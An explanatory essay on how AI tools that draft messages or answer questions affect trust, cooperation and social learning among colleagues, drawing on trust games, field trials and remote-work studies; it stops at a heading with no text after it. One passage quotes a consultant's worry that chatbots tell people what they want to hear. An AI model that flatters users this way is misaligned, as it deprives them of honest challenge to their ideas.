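# AI-mediated communication and human cooperation at work

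## What AI-mediated communication, cooperation and trust mean

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes, answers or sends messages on someone's behalf. It is now an ordinary part of office work. For example, a new employee who does not know which budget code to put on a travel claim can ask the colleague at the next desk, ask the company's chatbot, or send the colleague a courteous message written by the chatbot. She will probably get the code in any of these ways. But if she asks only the chatbot, the colleague does not find out that she is new and stuck, and she misses a chance to learn whether the colleague is patient or knows about budgets.

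*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup estimate that 30% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a week in 2026. Researchers disagree about whether this use weakens trust, cooperation and learning inside organisations, and some of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things. For example, one team may measure cooperation in coins, another in questionnaire answers and another in messages sent.

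### Three forms of AI-mediated communication

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined the term as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve some goal. Later work builds on this definition. One of their examples was Gmail's smart reply, which offers the user a few short answers to click on. They also described how such systems vary in magnitude, from correcting a spelling mistake to producing an entire message, and in autonomy, which is how much the system does without the sender's supervision. The AI can also work for the receiver, for instance by translating a message or estimating whether its sender is lying. Language models have since greatly increased the magnitude of everyday use, and Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce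 Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, describe systems that write longer messages suited to the ongoing conversation.

AI that writes or edits a message to a colleague fits this definition, but asking AI instead of a colleague does not. Hancock and colleagues explicitly excluded assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which do not represent another person, and neither does a chatbot that explains budget codes. Calling this AI-mediated communication stretches the term, but the reason to do so is that an exchange with a chatbot may replace one between two people. A researcher who looks only at the messages colleagues send will miss this change.

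This broader use of the term needs a limit, though. If the new employee would otherwise have looked in the finance manual, or guessed, the chatbot has replaced no colleague. Displacement, the replacement of contact with colleagues by use of AI, is hard to measure because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. It can also be indirect. Chow and colleagues point out that earlier research often compared asking AI with asking a person, whereas they study whether doing a task with AI changes how willing people are to approach a colleague afterwards.

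AI can also take part more independently. An AI delegate makes decisions or negotiates for a person, as when a scheduling system settles a meeting time for an employee. The 2020 definition covers delegates, despite their high degree of autonomy, because they still act on someone's behalf. An AI teammate, which does a share of a team's work and exchanges messages with its members, falls outside the definition because it does not act on behalf of any particular person.

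Current products blur these distinctions. Sundar and Lee distinguish AI as "converser", which holds a dialogue with a user, from AI as "co-author", which helps the user write to someone else. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) points out that agentic AI, which carries out a whole chain of tasks, moves between these roles. A single system might answer the employee's question, draft her request to the finance team and send it.

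People often ask AI how to handle a difficult conversation and then write the message themselves. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) call this AI-guided communication and distinguish it from AI-mediated communication because the person decides what to say and how. Their evidence is 26 interviews with people aged 19 to 30, mostly about friends, partners and family. A message written this way still counts as direct contact, meaning exchange between people, in person or at a distance, where no AI writes or answers for either side. But the AI's advice may have replaced a talk with another colleague who knew the recipient.

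### Cooperation, trust and social learning

Cooperation means giving something up so that others or the group gain more than is given up. An engineer who spends an hour on a fault that would have taken her colleague a day is cooperating, whether she does it out of kindness or to get a good review. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, also define cooperation by what people do, but they include coordination towards a shared goal, even when no one gives anything up.

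Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*). Because trust involves a willingness to take risks, predictability is not enough. In the paper's example, employees know that their superior will always punish the bearer of bad news, so they won't risk telling him anything. Trust can rest on a belief in someone's ability, benevolence or integrity, and these need not go together, so people may rely on a colleague's figures and still not tell her a secret.

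Cooperation without trust is common in organisations. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. This removes the risk, so the employee does not need to trust his colleague. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue more generally in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that enforceable contracts, monitoring and concern for reputation all secure cooperation between people who do not trust each other, and that distrust can even help by pushing people to build such safeguards. If they are right, people in a company could lose much of their trust in each other and still cooperate, though they would presumably spend more time checking on each other.

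People can also trust each other even if they rarely meet. In *Dormant Ties*, Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011) had executives on part-time business degrees get back in touch with people they had not communicated with for at least three years. The 129 who completed the study rated how much each contact cared about their welfare. Formerly close contacts averaged 5.47, compared with 5.86 for close contacts they were still in touch with and 4.17 for current but distant ones. The executives chose whom to call, which probably raised the ratings for old ties. Reviving a tie can also fail, sometimes dramatically. *The Reconnection Process*, which used interviews in the Italian textile industry and an experiment with US workers, traced failures to people who did not catch up properly and so did not trust where they stood with each other. Still, trust between people who once worked closely seems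 to fade slowly. If AI displaces contact in an established team, the loss may not show in ratings of trust for some time, but new employees have no past relationship with their colleagues to rely on.

Social learning is learning by watching, asking and working with other people. Much of it happens without anyone intending to teach. A new employee who asks a colleague about budget codes may overhear how the colleague calms an angry client, or discover that the person at the next desk is the one who understands the budget. Social learning needs some contact but not trust, since people can learn a great deal from a rival. Trust doesn't guarantee it either, because two old friends in the same firm may do such different work that neither learns from the other.

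### The games that measure cooperation and trust

Much of the experimental evidence comes from games that people play for money. In the public goods game, four players each start with 10 coins and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If everyone gives everything, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each player ends with 16. If no one gives, each ends with 10. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 48 and each player receives 12. The three givers end with 12, while the non-giver ends with 22 because she also kept her original 10.

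A player who gives one coin gets 0.4 back, and the other three players receive 1.2 between them. Giving a coin therefore costs the player 0.6 and brings the others twice as much, which is cooperation in the sense above. But whatever the others do, a player ends up 6 coins better off by giving nothing than by giving all 10.

The trust game has two players who move in turn. In a version that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan ran, the first player starts with $8 and can either keep it, which ends the game, or hand it over, which triples it to $24. The second player then either splits the money, $12 each, or keeps $20 and leaves the first player $4. A first player who cares only about money should hand it over if she thinks the chance of an equal split is above 50%. The game measures trust by whether the first player hands over the money and trustworthiness by whether the second player splits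 it.

Malhotra and Murnighan used the game to test how contracts affect trust, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* summarises the result. Some first players learned that their partner had opted for a binding contract, and all of them handed over the money. After two rounds they learned that the partner now rejected the contract, and the share handing over money fell to about 40%. Among pairs who never had a contract, about 86% of choices were trusting at the start, and trust did not fall in the same way in the third round. What had looked like perfect trust under the contract mostly disappeared without it. However, part of the drop may have a simpler cause, because a partner who turns down a contract he used to accept looks like he is planning to cheat.

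In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, defecting always earns more, but cooperating can earn more when the game is repeated. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round each time, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. If one player uses *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, a partner who always cooperates earns 30 on average and one who always defects earns 14. Two selfish players can therefore keep cooperating as long as they expect to meet again, as most colleagues do.

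The repeated game also suits research on AI because an experimenter can separately vary who the partner is and who the player thinks it is. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played against either a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This design separates the effect of how a machine plays from the effect of believing that the partner is a machine.

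These games cannot separate trust from cooperation, because a player who hands over her $8 is doing both at once. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) propose measuring trust by how seldom people check on each other. In their mathematical model of a repeated game, checking what the partner did slightly reduces a player's payoff. A tit-for-tat player checks every round, while a trusting player does so only until the partner has built up a good enough record. After that she checks occasionally, and returns to tit-for-tat if she catches a defection. Organisations could observe this kind of trust outside games, for example when a manager no longer rereads an analyst's figures.

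### What each kind of study can show

Surveys can show how people work with their colleagues in real jobs, but they are weak evidence about causes. If heavy users of AI report fewer close ties at work, using AI may have weakened their ties, or they may have turned to AI because they had nobody to ask.

Vignette studies get round this by asking people what they would do in imaginary situations, changing one feature of the situation while holding the rest fixed. Chow and colleagues collected 2,444 such judgements from 248 knowledge workers on whether they would turn to a colleague after doing a task with or without AI. They chose this method partly because controlled experiments in real workplaces can be infeasible or too expensive, and partly because vignettes can describe tools that few companies have adopted yet. However, they measured intentions, which may differ from what people do at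 work. Someone who intends to ask a colleague might decide not to interrupt him when he is busy, or might ask him over lunch without having planned to.

Laboratory games record what people do, often with money at stake, but the stakes are small and the participants have little relationship with each other. *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust*, by Schilke, Powell and Schweitzer, covers 204 experiments published up to 2020, of which 61% had people act and make decisions and 39% used vignettes. Where participants could earn a bonus for their decisions, the median bonus was $6. Most of the experiments dealt with trust between two people, and with trust in the other person's benevolence. Trust in a colleague's ability, which is surely what an AI-written report puts in doubt, has been studied much less. Trust was measured as an outcome in 179 of the experiments and varied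 as a cause in only 14, so researchers know far more about what changes trust than about the effects of those changes.

A randomised trial assigns people or teams by chance to have a tool or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. Trials run inside companies provide the best evidence there is on real working relationships, but comparing individuals can mislead, because a change in one person's contact also changes their colleagues' contact. For example, two colleagues might each ask the other five questions a week, making ten exchanges. If one of them gets an AI assistant and asks two fewer questions, both now take part in eight exchanges. A researcher who compares the two people's total contact finds no difference, although contact has fallen by a fifth. Assigning whole teams avoids most of this problem but requires many teams.

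Trials also tend to count what a company already records, such as messages and meetings, which don't measure trust. If trust can last three years after contact ends, as the executives' ratings suggest, a three-month trial may well find less contact but no change in trust, and it won't show what happens later.

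## The argument that AI weakens working relationships

Many people who worry about AI at work start from a loss they have noticed themselves. Daniel Deceuster, a marketing director at a nonprofit, used to message a designer when he needed a square version of a logo, and he met the engineers when he wanted a new dashboard. Now he uses Claude or ChatGPT instead. In *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social* (2026), he estimates that he interacts with his colleagues about 50% less than before. He says they have never got so much done, but that the loss makes him sad.

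One man's estimate is weak evidence about offices in general, and fewer messages about logos need not harm anyone. The argument that losing such messages does harm has five steps. Ties between colleagues form as a by-product of small requests, favours and shared problems. AI removes the need for many of these. When AI drafts the messages that remain, it also removes the evidence that the sender made an effort. Nobody replaces the lost contact, because most of its benefit goes to other people. Trust, coordination and learning then decline, though people are slow to notice. Different writers stress different steps, and the argument is strongest when all five hold.

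### Ties as a by-product of work

*Why Your Colleagues Don’t Talk Anymore* (2026), which summarises an article by Aki Ito of Business Insider, describes bringing people together as an unspoken purpose of offices. People found mentors, confidants and sometimes spouses there, although few had taken the job for that reason.

In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), the sociologist James Coleman argued that most social capital, his term for relations between people that help them get things done, appears or disappears as a by-product of other activities. In *The Creation and Destruction of Social Capital* (1988), he described a network with skills in the people and social capital in the lines between them. A company that keeps all its skilled staff can therefore still lose some of the social capital that made them productive.

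Research on social exchange explains why a favour can build a tie when a purchase usually doesn't. Farh, Lanaj and Ilies, in *Resource-based Contingencies of when Team-member Exchange Helps Member Performance in Teams*, describe social exchange as an open-ended stream of giving and receiving. Nobody fixes what is due or when, so each side has to trust the other to do something in return eventually. They draw on Peter Blau, who argued in 1964 that people are also obliged to accept help, and that turning it down amounts to "a refusal of friendship". An engineer who offers to check a colleague's code and hears that a chatbot has already done it may feel slightly rebuffed.

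Team-member exchange, a concept Seers introduced in 1989, applies this to teams. It is the overall quality of the exchange relationship between one member and the rest of the team. One item in Seers's questionnaire, which Chow and colleagues quote, measures how often teammates ask a member to help out in busy situations. In studies of AI, the questionnaire score may fall because teammates get answers from a chatbot instead, even though they like and trust each other as much as before.

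Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, counted reciprocal services among the things that make a tie strong, along with time, emotional intensity and mutual confiding. But he was mainly interested in weak ties, because they connect groups that otherwise have no contact. If a marketing manager is close friends with a designer, her other close friends will probably get to know him too, so news from the design team can reach them by several routes. If she knows him only because she sometimes asks for a logo, she may be the only person in marketing who knows any designer, and news between the two departments would depend on her.

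Granovetter's data came from people near Boston who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had heard about the new job through a contact, only 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 27.8% saw the contact once a year or less. Granovetter acknowledged that chance alone might produce such a pattern, because most of anyone's ties are weak, but he considered this objection inconclusive. If he was right about weak ties, Deceuster's messages to designers and engineers did more for the organisation than their content suggests. AI could reduce contact between departments while close friendships within them continue as before.

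Many ties between colleagues probably form as a by-product of needing each other's help, but not all do. Chow and colleagues describe a 1986 study of Bell Labs, which found that the research laboratory's star performers were no cleverer than their colleagues but had proactively built networks of people to consult. A study would refute the by-product claim if it showed that colleagues who need each other's help grow no closer than colleagues who don't. Comparing existing pairs would not be enough, because people prefer to ask those they already like. A firm could test the claim better by randomly assigning new employees to tasks they can do alone or to tasks that require help.

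### What AI takes away

In an early study of ChatGPT at work, Retkowsky, Hafermalz and Huysman found that employees used it to search for information, brainstorm, structure content, write first drafts, embellish text and proofread their work. Employees might once have asked colleagues for help with several of these tasks, and the researchers warned of a threat to "knowledge ties". In an interview with her university, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Huysman also said that exchanging knowledge used to build trust within teams, but tools like ChatGPT let people work without consulting anyone.

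Besides being convenient, AI can spare people the discomfort of asking a colleague for help. Chow and colleagues describe the help-seeker's dilemma, in which people want help but asking for it reveals what they don't know. Neil Ripley, a communications executive, says in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* that Google's Gemini works for him as "the colleague with no drama", partly because it won't judge him for a dumb question. Chow and colleagues also cite research by Zhai and Qu, who found that people felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from colleagues, and so sought more help from AI later. For Coleman, that debt was part of the value of asking, because the helper could call in the favour later, and colleagues lose that opportunity when people ask AI instead.

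AI may also make it less acceptable to ask colleagues questions. The economist Thomas Weinandy tells Axios that he now feels a little annoyed when someone asks him a question that a quick search could have answered. If many people come to feel this way, even employees who never use AI will hesitate to ask.

Edwige Sacco, head of workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, is less worried. She says she has seen no data showing that people interact less on "the things that matter". But if working relationships grow out of trivial requests, even a question about a budget code matters. The claim that AI removes such requests can be tested, and it is false if people with AI still ask their colleagues as often as before.

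AI also writes some of the messages that colleagues still send each other. *The rise of 'social offloading'* (Munis, 2026) describes an employee who suspected that AI had written a message from her boss. She asked an AI tool what the message meant, and the tool offered to draft her reply. She concluded that her boss's AI was talking to hers, and that she would never work out how to deal with him. The story comes from Leena Rinne of Skillsoft, which sells AI tools for practising difficult conversations, so Rinne has a commercial interest in the problem. *How AI Damages Work Relationships* (Gallo, 2026) warns that people are handing AI the interactions that used to build trust.

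The argument is that a considerate message used to show that the sender had spent time on it, and with AI drafting it no longer does. This would be wrong if recipients gave senders as much credit for AI-drafted messages as for ones they wrote themselves, or if they could still recognise care in details that only the sender would know. The argument also involves a value judgement. Some people think a colleague owes them some personal effort when the subject is delicate, while others would rather have a clear message, whoever or whatever wrote it.

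### Why nobody replaces the lost contact

Coleman thought that people who no longer needed each other's help would often let contact lapse, even if it was valuable. People ask for favours because they need something, he argued, and don't consider that asking adds to a stock of goodwill. He compared this with a mother who helps to hold a school's parents together and then takes a full-time job. Her decision may be reasonable for her and her family, but the other parents lose contacts that depended on her.

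An invented example shows the same problem in an office. An analyst in a team of five has a question. Asking a colleague would take her 5 minutes longer than asking AI, and would also take 5 minutes of the colleague's time. But the two would then know each other better, which would later save each team member 3 minutes, or 15 in total. The analyst uses AI because asking the colleague would leave her 2 minutes worse off. The colleague would also lose 2 minutes, but the other three members would gain 9 between them, so the team would gain 5 minutes overall. Asking a colleague is like putting a coin into the pot in the public goods game, where each player does better by keeping the coin.

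The conclusion depends on how much time the conversation later saves. The conversation takes 10 minutes in all, so if it later saves the team less than that, the team is better off when the analyst uses AI. If it saves more than 25 minutes, the analyst's own fifth is more than the 5 minutes she spends, so she has a selfish reason to ask her colleague. The argument therefore applies to savings between 10 and 25 minutes. In a team of ten that shared the saving equally, the range would be 10 to 50 minutes, so larger groups have more to lose from leaving the choice to each person.

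Coleman made an exception for organisations that sell what they produce, because whoever builds such an organisation can capture the benefit. An employer gains from the minutes her staff save later, so she has a reason to pay for shared lunches and joint projects, or to ask people to take certain questions to each other. But she must first notice that something is missing, and it is easier to see 5 minutes saved today than 15 minutes lost over the next year.

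Employees may also make up for the lost contact themselves. Chow and colleagues cite a study that associated frequent AI use at work with loneliness, but also found that such use increased people's need for company and led them to help their colleagues more. If this helping fully restored the lost contact, this step of the argument would be false. Whether it does is a factual question, but adding up the team's minutes also requires a judgement about how much each person's time counts. If the colleague is an expert whom everyone interrupts, her 5 minutes may deserve more weight than the 9 that the others gain.

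### Why the decline may show late

The last step in the argument is that less contact leads to lower trust, worse coordination and less learning. Japanese carmakers bought many of their parts from outside suppliers and still controlled quality and delivery, which American firms did by making more of the parts themselves. Coleman attributed the difference to closer relations of trust in Japan. Lock Lee, in *If AI Is Your Best Friend at Work*, fears that weaker informal networks inside companies will lead to a loss of trust between peers, and then of collaboration.

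Granovetter proposed that whether people trust a leader they have never met depends heavily on having a go-between who knows the leader and can vouch for him. He used this to explain why the Italian community in Boston's West End could not organise against the redevelopment that destroyed it. An observer living there would have seen close-knit groups everywhere, but would have needed an "aerial view" of the whole network to see that few ties connected them. By the same reasoning, every team in a company could report warm relations in the annual survey while the ties between teams disappeared.

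Several writers expect the damage to come later than the benefits. In *Generative AI and the social fabric of organizations* (2025), Mousavi and Huysman warn that a focus on short-term measures such as productivity can hide this damage. They expect AI to disrupt the flow of expertise, trust and collegiality if organisations leave its use to chance, but think deliberate use could strengthen all of these. Kelly Monahan, a workplace consultant, tells Axios that organisations are more efficient now but will be "fractured" in two years. She particularly worries that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, whereas colleagues sharpen ideas by challenging them. Axios also reports that some engineers at Anthropic have noticed fewer opportunities for mentorship.

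A delay is plausible, since trust seemed to fade slowly among the executives who revived old ties. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because its supporters can say that any study finding no harm ended too soon. Monahan's figure of two years can at least be checked. If contact fell in firms that adopted AI, and trust, coordination and learning held up for several years afterwards, this part of the argument would fail. If they did decline, researchers would still have to rule out other causes. Rinne herself blames AI less than she blames companies that have cut middle managers, and with them much of the coaching.

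Weaker ties may not reduce performance. Farh and colleagues call the evidence linking team-member exchange to performance equivocal. In their own study of simulated teams, strong exchange improved a member's performance when teammates had high cognitive ability, or when the leader lacked it. A second experiment, using an imagined scenario, suggested that this is because people feel obliged to use what their teammates tell them. That helps when the teammates are right, but it can also lead someone to follow a friend's poor advice when better advice is available. Farh and colleagues did not study AI, but if AI gives better answers than teammates do, feeling less obliged to teammates could improve the work. Even if AI were proven to reduce trust, companies would still have to judge how much trust to give up for faster work.

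### Being needed

A further claim is that contact with colleagues is valuable in itself, because being asked for help gives people a sense of mattering, the feeling that others notice them and that they have something to offer. One Anthropic employee told Axios, "I like working with people, and it's sad that I 'need' them less now". The claim about mattering concerns the colleagues in such cases, who find that they are needed less. In *The human side of AI*, Runyon raises the broader worry that people who deal with AI instead of colleagues may lose meaning and purpose at work.

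In the example of the analyst, the feeling of mattering would change the calculation. If her colleague enjoys being asked enough to make up for the 5 minutes it takes, only the analyst's own 5 minutes count against the conversation, and it is worth having whenever it later saves more than 5 minutes, rather than 10. If the colleague is tired of interruptions, it must save more than 10. The claim that requests make people feel that they matter can be tested, and it would fail if people who received fewer requests felt no less valued or were simply relieved. Even if the claim is true, whether an employer should keep a slower way of working to preserve that feeling is a value judgment. Receiving fewer requests could also make people feel more valued. A designer who no longer converts logos may feel this way because the requests that still reach her need her skill.

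## The arguments that AI helps cooperation, or that its effect depends on use

Some researchers expect AI to strengthen working relationships, for reasons such as the time it saves. A designer who no longer converts logos may spend that time with colleagues. Other researchers think the effect depends on a company's norms, what it rewards, and whether colleagues can see each other's use of AI. Both groups can accept that AI takes over many small requests, but they doubt that this must weaken ties between colleagues.

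### More time for colleagues, and more to tell them

Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, propose two ways AI could bring coworkers together. As a "self-automator", it does part of an employee's work, which frees time for collaboration. As a "knowledge catalyst", it makes the employee more valuable as a source of knowledge. For example, an account manager whose AI assistant can search the company's old projects may quickly tell a colleague which coworkers have dealt with a similar client, and the colleague will probably come back with another question. The researchers tested these ideas in a randomised trial with 316 employees at a European technology services firm. Employees with an assistant became more central in the firm's networks over three months.

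The argument about time works even if AI replaces some contact between colleagues. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours a week with colleagues, including 2 on questions that AI can answer. AI saves her those 2 hours and another 4 that she used to spend writing reports. If she spends more than 2 of these 6 spare hours with colleagues, she will spend more time with them than before.

But she may not do so, because her manager may ask for more reports, or her colleagues may have no AI and be too busy to talk. A conversation, like a favour, may also mostly benefit other people, which leaves her too little reason to start one, although she gives up less by spending an hour on it when she is less busy. She may start one anyway if she enjoys it. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, lists people's enjoyment of connecting with others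 as one of three pillars of teamwork.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 knowledge workers in several industries. Half received an AI tool inside the applications they already used for email, documents and meetings. If AI helps cooperation by saving time, people with the tool should spend less time on email and documents and more with each other. The argument would fail if they used all the saved time to write more documents, or went home earlier.

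The argument about knowledge may be weaker when everyone has the same assistant. In the trial at the technology firm, only some employees had the assistant, so they could offer colleagues something new. If everyone had it, the account manager's colleague could ask it about old projects himself. He would still need her for what nobody wrote down, such as why a client left, and AI might also help her answer harder questions than she could before. But these advantages could be smaller than the one she had when few people had the assistant.

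AI may also help specialists understand each other. An earlier version of the same study, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, describes AI as a "translator" that makes collaboration easier, while the revision calls it a "self-automator". Either role could explain why employees became more central. An engineer might ask AI to explain a sales forecast before she meets the sales team, and then have a better conversation with them. At Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues found that professionals who used AI produced balanced solutions regardless of their background. This could mean that technical and commercial staff now find it easier to work together, but it could equally mean that they need each other less. Researchers can't tell which from the quality of the proposals, but they could find out by counting how often the two departments talk.

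### The cost of asking for help

Some conversations never happen because asking for help is too uncomfortable. In the help-seeker's dilemma, a person must weigh the help they need against looking incompetent and owing a favour. Chow and colleagues add that status and power complicate the choice.

Suppose a colleague's help would save an employee 40 minutes, but she would give up 30 minutes to avoid looking incompetent and another 15 to avoid owing a favour. Those add up to 45, so she doesn't ask. Now suppose AI explains the basics, which saves her 10 minutes and leaves 30 for the colleague to save. She can ask a better question and show that she has already tried, so she would give up only 10 minutes to avoid looking incompetent. With the 15 for the favour, that makes 25, which is less than 30, so she asks. If AI had saved her 20 minutes instead of 10, the colleague's help would save her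 only 20, and she still wouldn't ask. AI therefore encourages people to ask colleagues only when it reduces their reluctance to ask by more than it reduces the time a colleague's help would save.

An experiment with earlier technology shows that people ask for help sooner when asking is socially easier. *Overcoming the Help-Seeker's Dilemma* (Cleavenger and Munyon, 2015) describes a work scenario in which participants were bound to fail but could request help through a computer channel. During the work period, 83% asked. They asked sooner when they could do so anonymously, when helping was a strong norm, and when their goals depended heavily on each other's. The computer itself could not give them the answer, so the experiment shows how people decide when to ask a person, but not whether they would prefer to ask a machine. Anonymity also has a drawback, because it keeps helpers from getting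 to know the people who ask.

The fear that asking for help makes a person look incompetent may be mistaken. *Seeking Help May Enhance Perceptions of Competence* (2026) suggests that asking can improve a person's reputation. If so, someone who takes every awkward question to a chatbot avoids a risk that was mostly imaginary, and never learns that her colleagues would have thought well of her for asking.

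### When fewer requests are better

Requests also take up their recipients' time. Cross, Rebele and Grant report in *Collaborative Overload* that the time managers and employees spend on collaborative activities has grown by 50% or more over two decades. At many companies, meetings, phone calls and email take up around 80% of the week, and people take their own work home. Collaborative overload is when these demands exhaust people and leave them too little time for work they must do alone.

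The demands of collaboration fall very unevenly. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Organizational Collaboration's Dirty Little Secret*, Cross and his co-authors studied over 300 organisations and found that 3 to 5% of employees generated 20 to 35% of the collaborations that added value. In a firm of 100 people with 1,000 such collaborations a month, four people might generate 280, an average of 70 each, compared with 7.5 for each of the other 96.

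AI that answers employees' questions can help experts but harm newcomers. If it answered 20 of the questions that each of the four experts used to get, each would still have 50 exchanges and would probably be relieved. But a new employee who used to ask five of those questions, and had only seven or eight exchanges a month in all, would lose most of her contact with colleagues, including the people most worth knowing.

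AI could also spread an expert's knowledge without taking her time, for example by drawing on documents she wrote. The World Economic Forum's *Is teamwork slowing you down?* (2016) reports that people whose colleagues need their information but not their time are much more satisfied with their careers than people whose time and energy are in greater demand. This is a correlation, and people who dislike their jobs may mind interruptions more. When colleagues get an expert's knowledge through a chatbot, she may also get no thanks and may not know who used it.

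If employees ask colleagues for help less often, the requests they still make could be better ones. Research by Yihao Liu, Fan Xuan Chen and others, as described by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, distinguishes autonomous help-seeking, asking in order to master a task, from dependent help-seeking, asking a colleague to solve the problem. Employees who sought autonomous help felt more competent and got better ratings from their supervisors, while dependent help-seeking brought no such advantage. If AI takes over the requests for quick solutions, colleagues may have more conversations that people learn from.

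AI can explain things as well as solve them, so it may also replace the questions people ask colleagues in order to learn. Even a request that teaches nobody anything, such as one for a logo, can build a relationship. Fewer requests could therefore improve the quality of the work, which is mostly what people who welcome the change have in mind, while also weakening the relationships that others worry about.

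### Norms, visibility and incentives

Yasseri and colleagues take from science and technology studies the idea that technologies have no fixed social consequences. They argue that the benefits of combining people with AI depend on how organisations arrange roles, incentives, reliance and accountability. Mousavi and Huysman likewise think the outcome depends on whether organisations manage AI use deliberately. In her slides, Huysman writes that AI can "democratize" knowledge by reducing people's dependence on others, but asks whether work will become a "collection of one-man bands".

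The claim that AI's effect on cooperation depends on use is hard to refute, because almost any mixture of results would fit it. Testing it requires specifying which conditions matter and how much difference they make. Cleavenger and Munyon's results suggest that AI should displace fewer requests to colleagues where people expect colleagues to help each other, or share a goal, than where each person works for herself. The effect of letting colleagues see an employee's exchanges with AI is harder to predict. Chow and colleagues reasoned that it would make asking them for help easier, because they would already know the background. But the employee might also see no need to ask, since colleagues could step in unprompted, or might feel embarrassed that they could see her questions. In their vignette study, people were more willing to ask when their AI use was visible.

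A company could test the role of incentives by randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI and to receive individual or team bonuses. Suppose people without AI make 10 requests to colleagues a week under either bonus. With AI, they make 6 under individual bonuses, a drop of 4, and 11 under team bonuses, a rise of 1. The average effect is a drop of 1.5, but that describes neither group well, and the company can choose which result it gets by choosing the bonus. If people with AI instead made 6 requests under individual bonuses and 7 under team bonuses, incentives would still make a difference, but AI would reduce contact in both cases. That result would support concerns about AI more than the view that its effect depends on use.

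Chow and colleagues note that people in many organisations mostly use AI privately. Even if visible use protects relationships much better than private use, AI could still harm relationships in most offices if few companies adopt visible use. AI may also change the norms that are supposed to control its effects, if more people come to share Thomas Weinandy's annoyance at questions a quick search could answer. A company with strong helping norms could introduce AI without harm at first and then slowly lose those norms. A study that measured norms only at the start would miss this.

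### The internet at home

People have worried about new communication technology before. In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate.

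*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), a follow-up of 208 people from the original study, reports that the harm mostly disappeared. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001), by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, reports that heavier use was associated with more depressive symptoms in the first 12 to 18 months but with fewer after that. The link with loneliness also disappeared, and of the earlier effects only the increase in stress remained. Kelly Monahan expects the opposite pattern from AI, with the harm appearing later.

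The same researchers also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or television. Heavier internet users gained larger social circles, more face-to-face contact and more trust in people, though the effects were small (coefficients between 0.07 and 0.15). Extraverts benefited more, while introverts who used the internet heavily became lonelier. The researchers had hoped to run a randomised experiment by giving half of the computer buyers free internet access, but within six months 84% of the other half had also got online. They could then only compare heavier and lighter users, which gives weaker evidence about causes. Trials of AI at work face a similar difficulty, because employees without the company's tool can use a chatbot on their phones.

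Kiesler and colleagues suggest that the harm faded because the internet became more useful socially as participants' friends and relatives joined it, and because online services improved. A technology that transmits messages becomes more useful as more people join it. AI can help people communicate by translating or drafting messages, but it can also answer an employee's question itself. When her colleagues get AI too, that may give her no added reason to contact them, and it may give them less reason to contact her.

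People in the 1990s also used the internet to look things up, and accounting for differences in how they used it did not noticeably change the results. But a new employee in 1998 could not learn what a company's budget codes meant from a web page. Search tools and databases inside companies are a closer precedent because, like AI, they can replace a question to a colleague. Chow and colleagues say evidence on how such technology affects help-seeking at work remains limited.

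### The move to remote work

Remote work is a less reassuring precedent. Yang and colleagues (2022) found that communication at Microsoft became more siloed after the company moved to remote work. In *Dynamic Silos*, Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in 362 billion email receipts from 4,361 organisations. Modularity, a score for how far communication stays within groups instead of crossing between them, rose in 2020. People also sent more email that year, so someone who counted only messages would have concluded that colleagues were more connected.

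At Microsoft, modularity rose from 0.807 in February 2020 to 0.820 in March, when the company ordered staff to work from home. The rise was small, but about ten times as large as the change between the same months in 2019. Six of the seven parts of the company studied followed the general pattern. The exception included staff who ran the control centre during the crisis. They reduced contact within their own group and kept or formed connections with others. This supports the view that effects depend on conditions, since people whose task required contact across groups maintained it even when working remotely.

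Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, studied emails among 2,834 MIT faculty and postdocs to track weak ties, which connect otherwise separate parts of the network. When the campus closed in March 2020, the number of new weak ties per weekday fell by 38.7%. The drop was clearest between researchers from different labs within 150 metres of each other, who would often have met by chance. Some of these ties returned when people came back for part of the week in autumn 2021.

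Remote work removed chance meetings between people who still needed each other's help. AI reduces that need but doesn't stop people from meeting, so an office where they still have lunch together may keep many of its weak ties. But bringing people back to the office would not necessarily lead them to ask each other the questions they now ask a chatbot. The researchers also could not fully separate the effects of distance from those of the pandemic, which changed much else in people's lives.

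### What the three views disagree about

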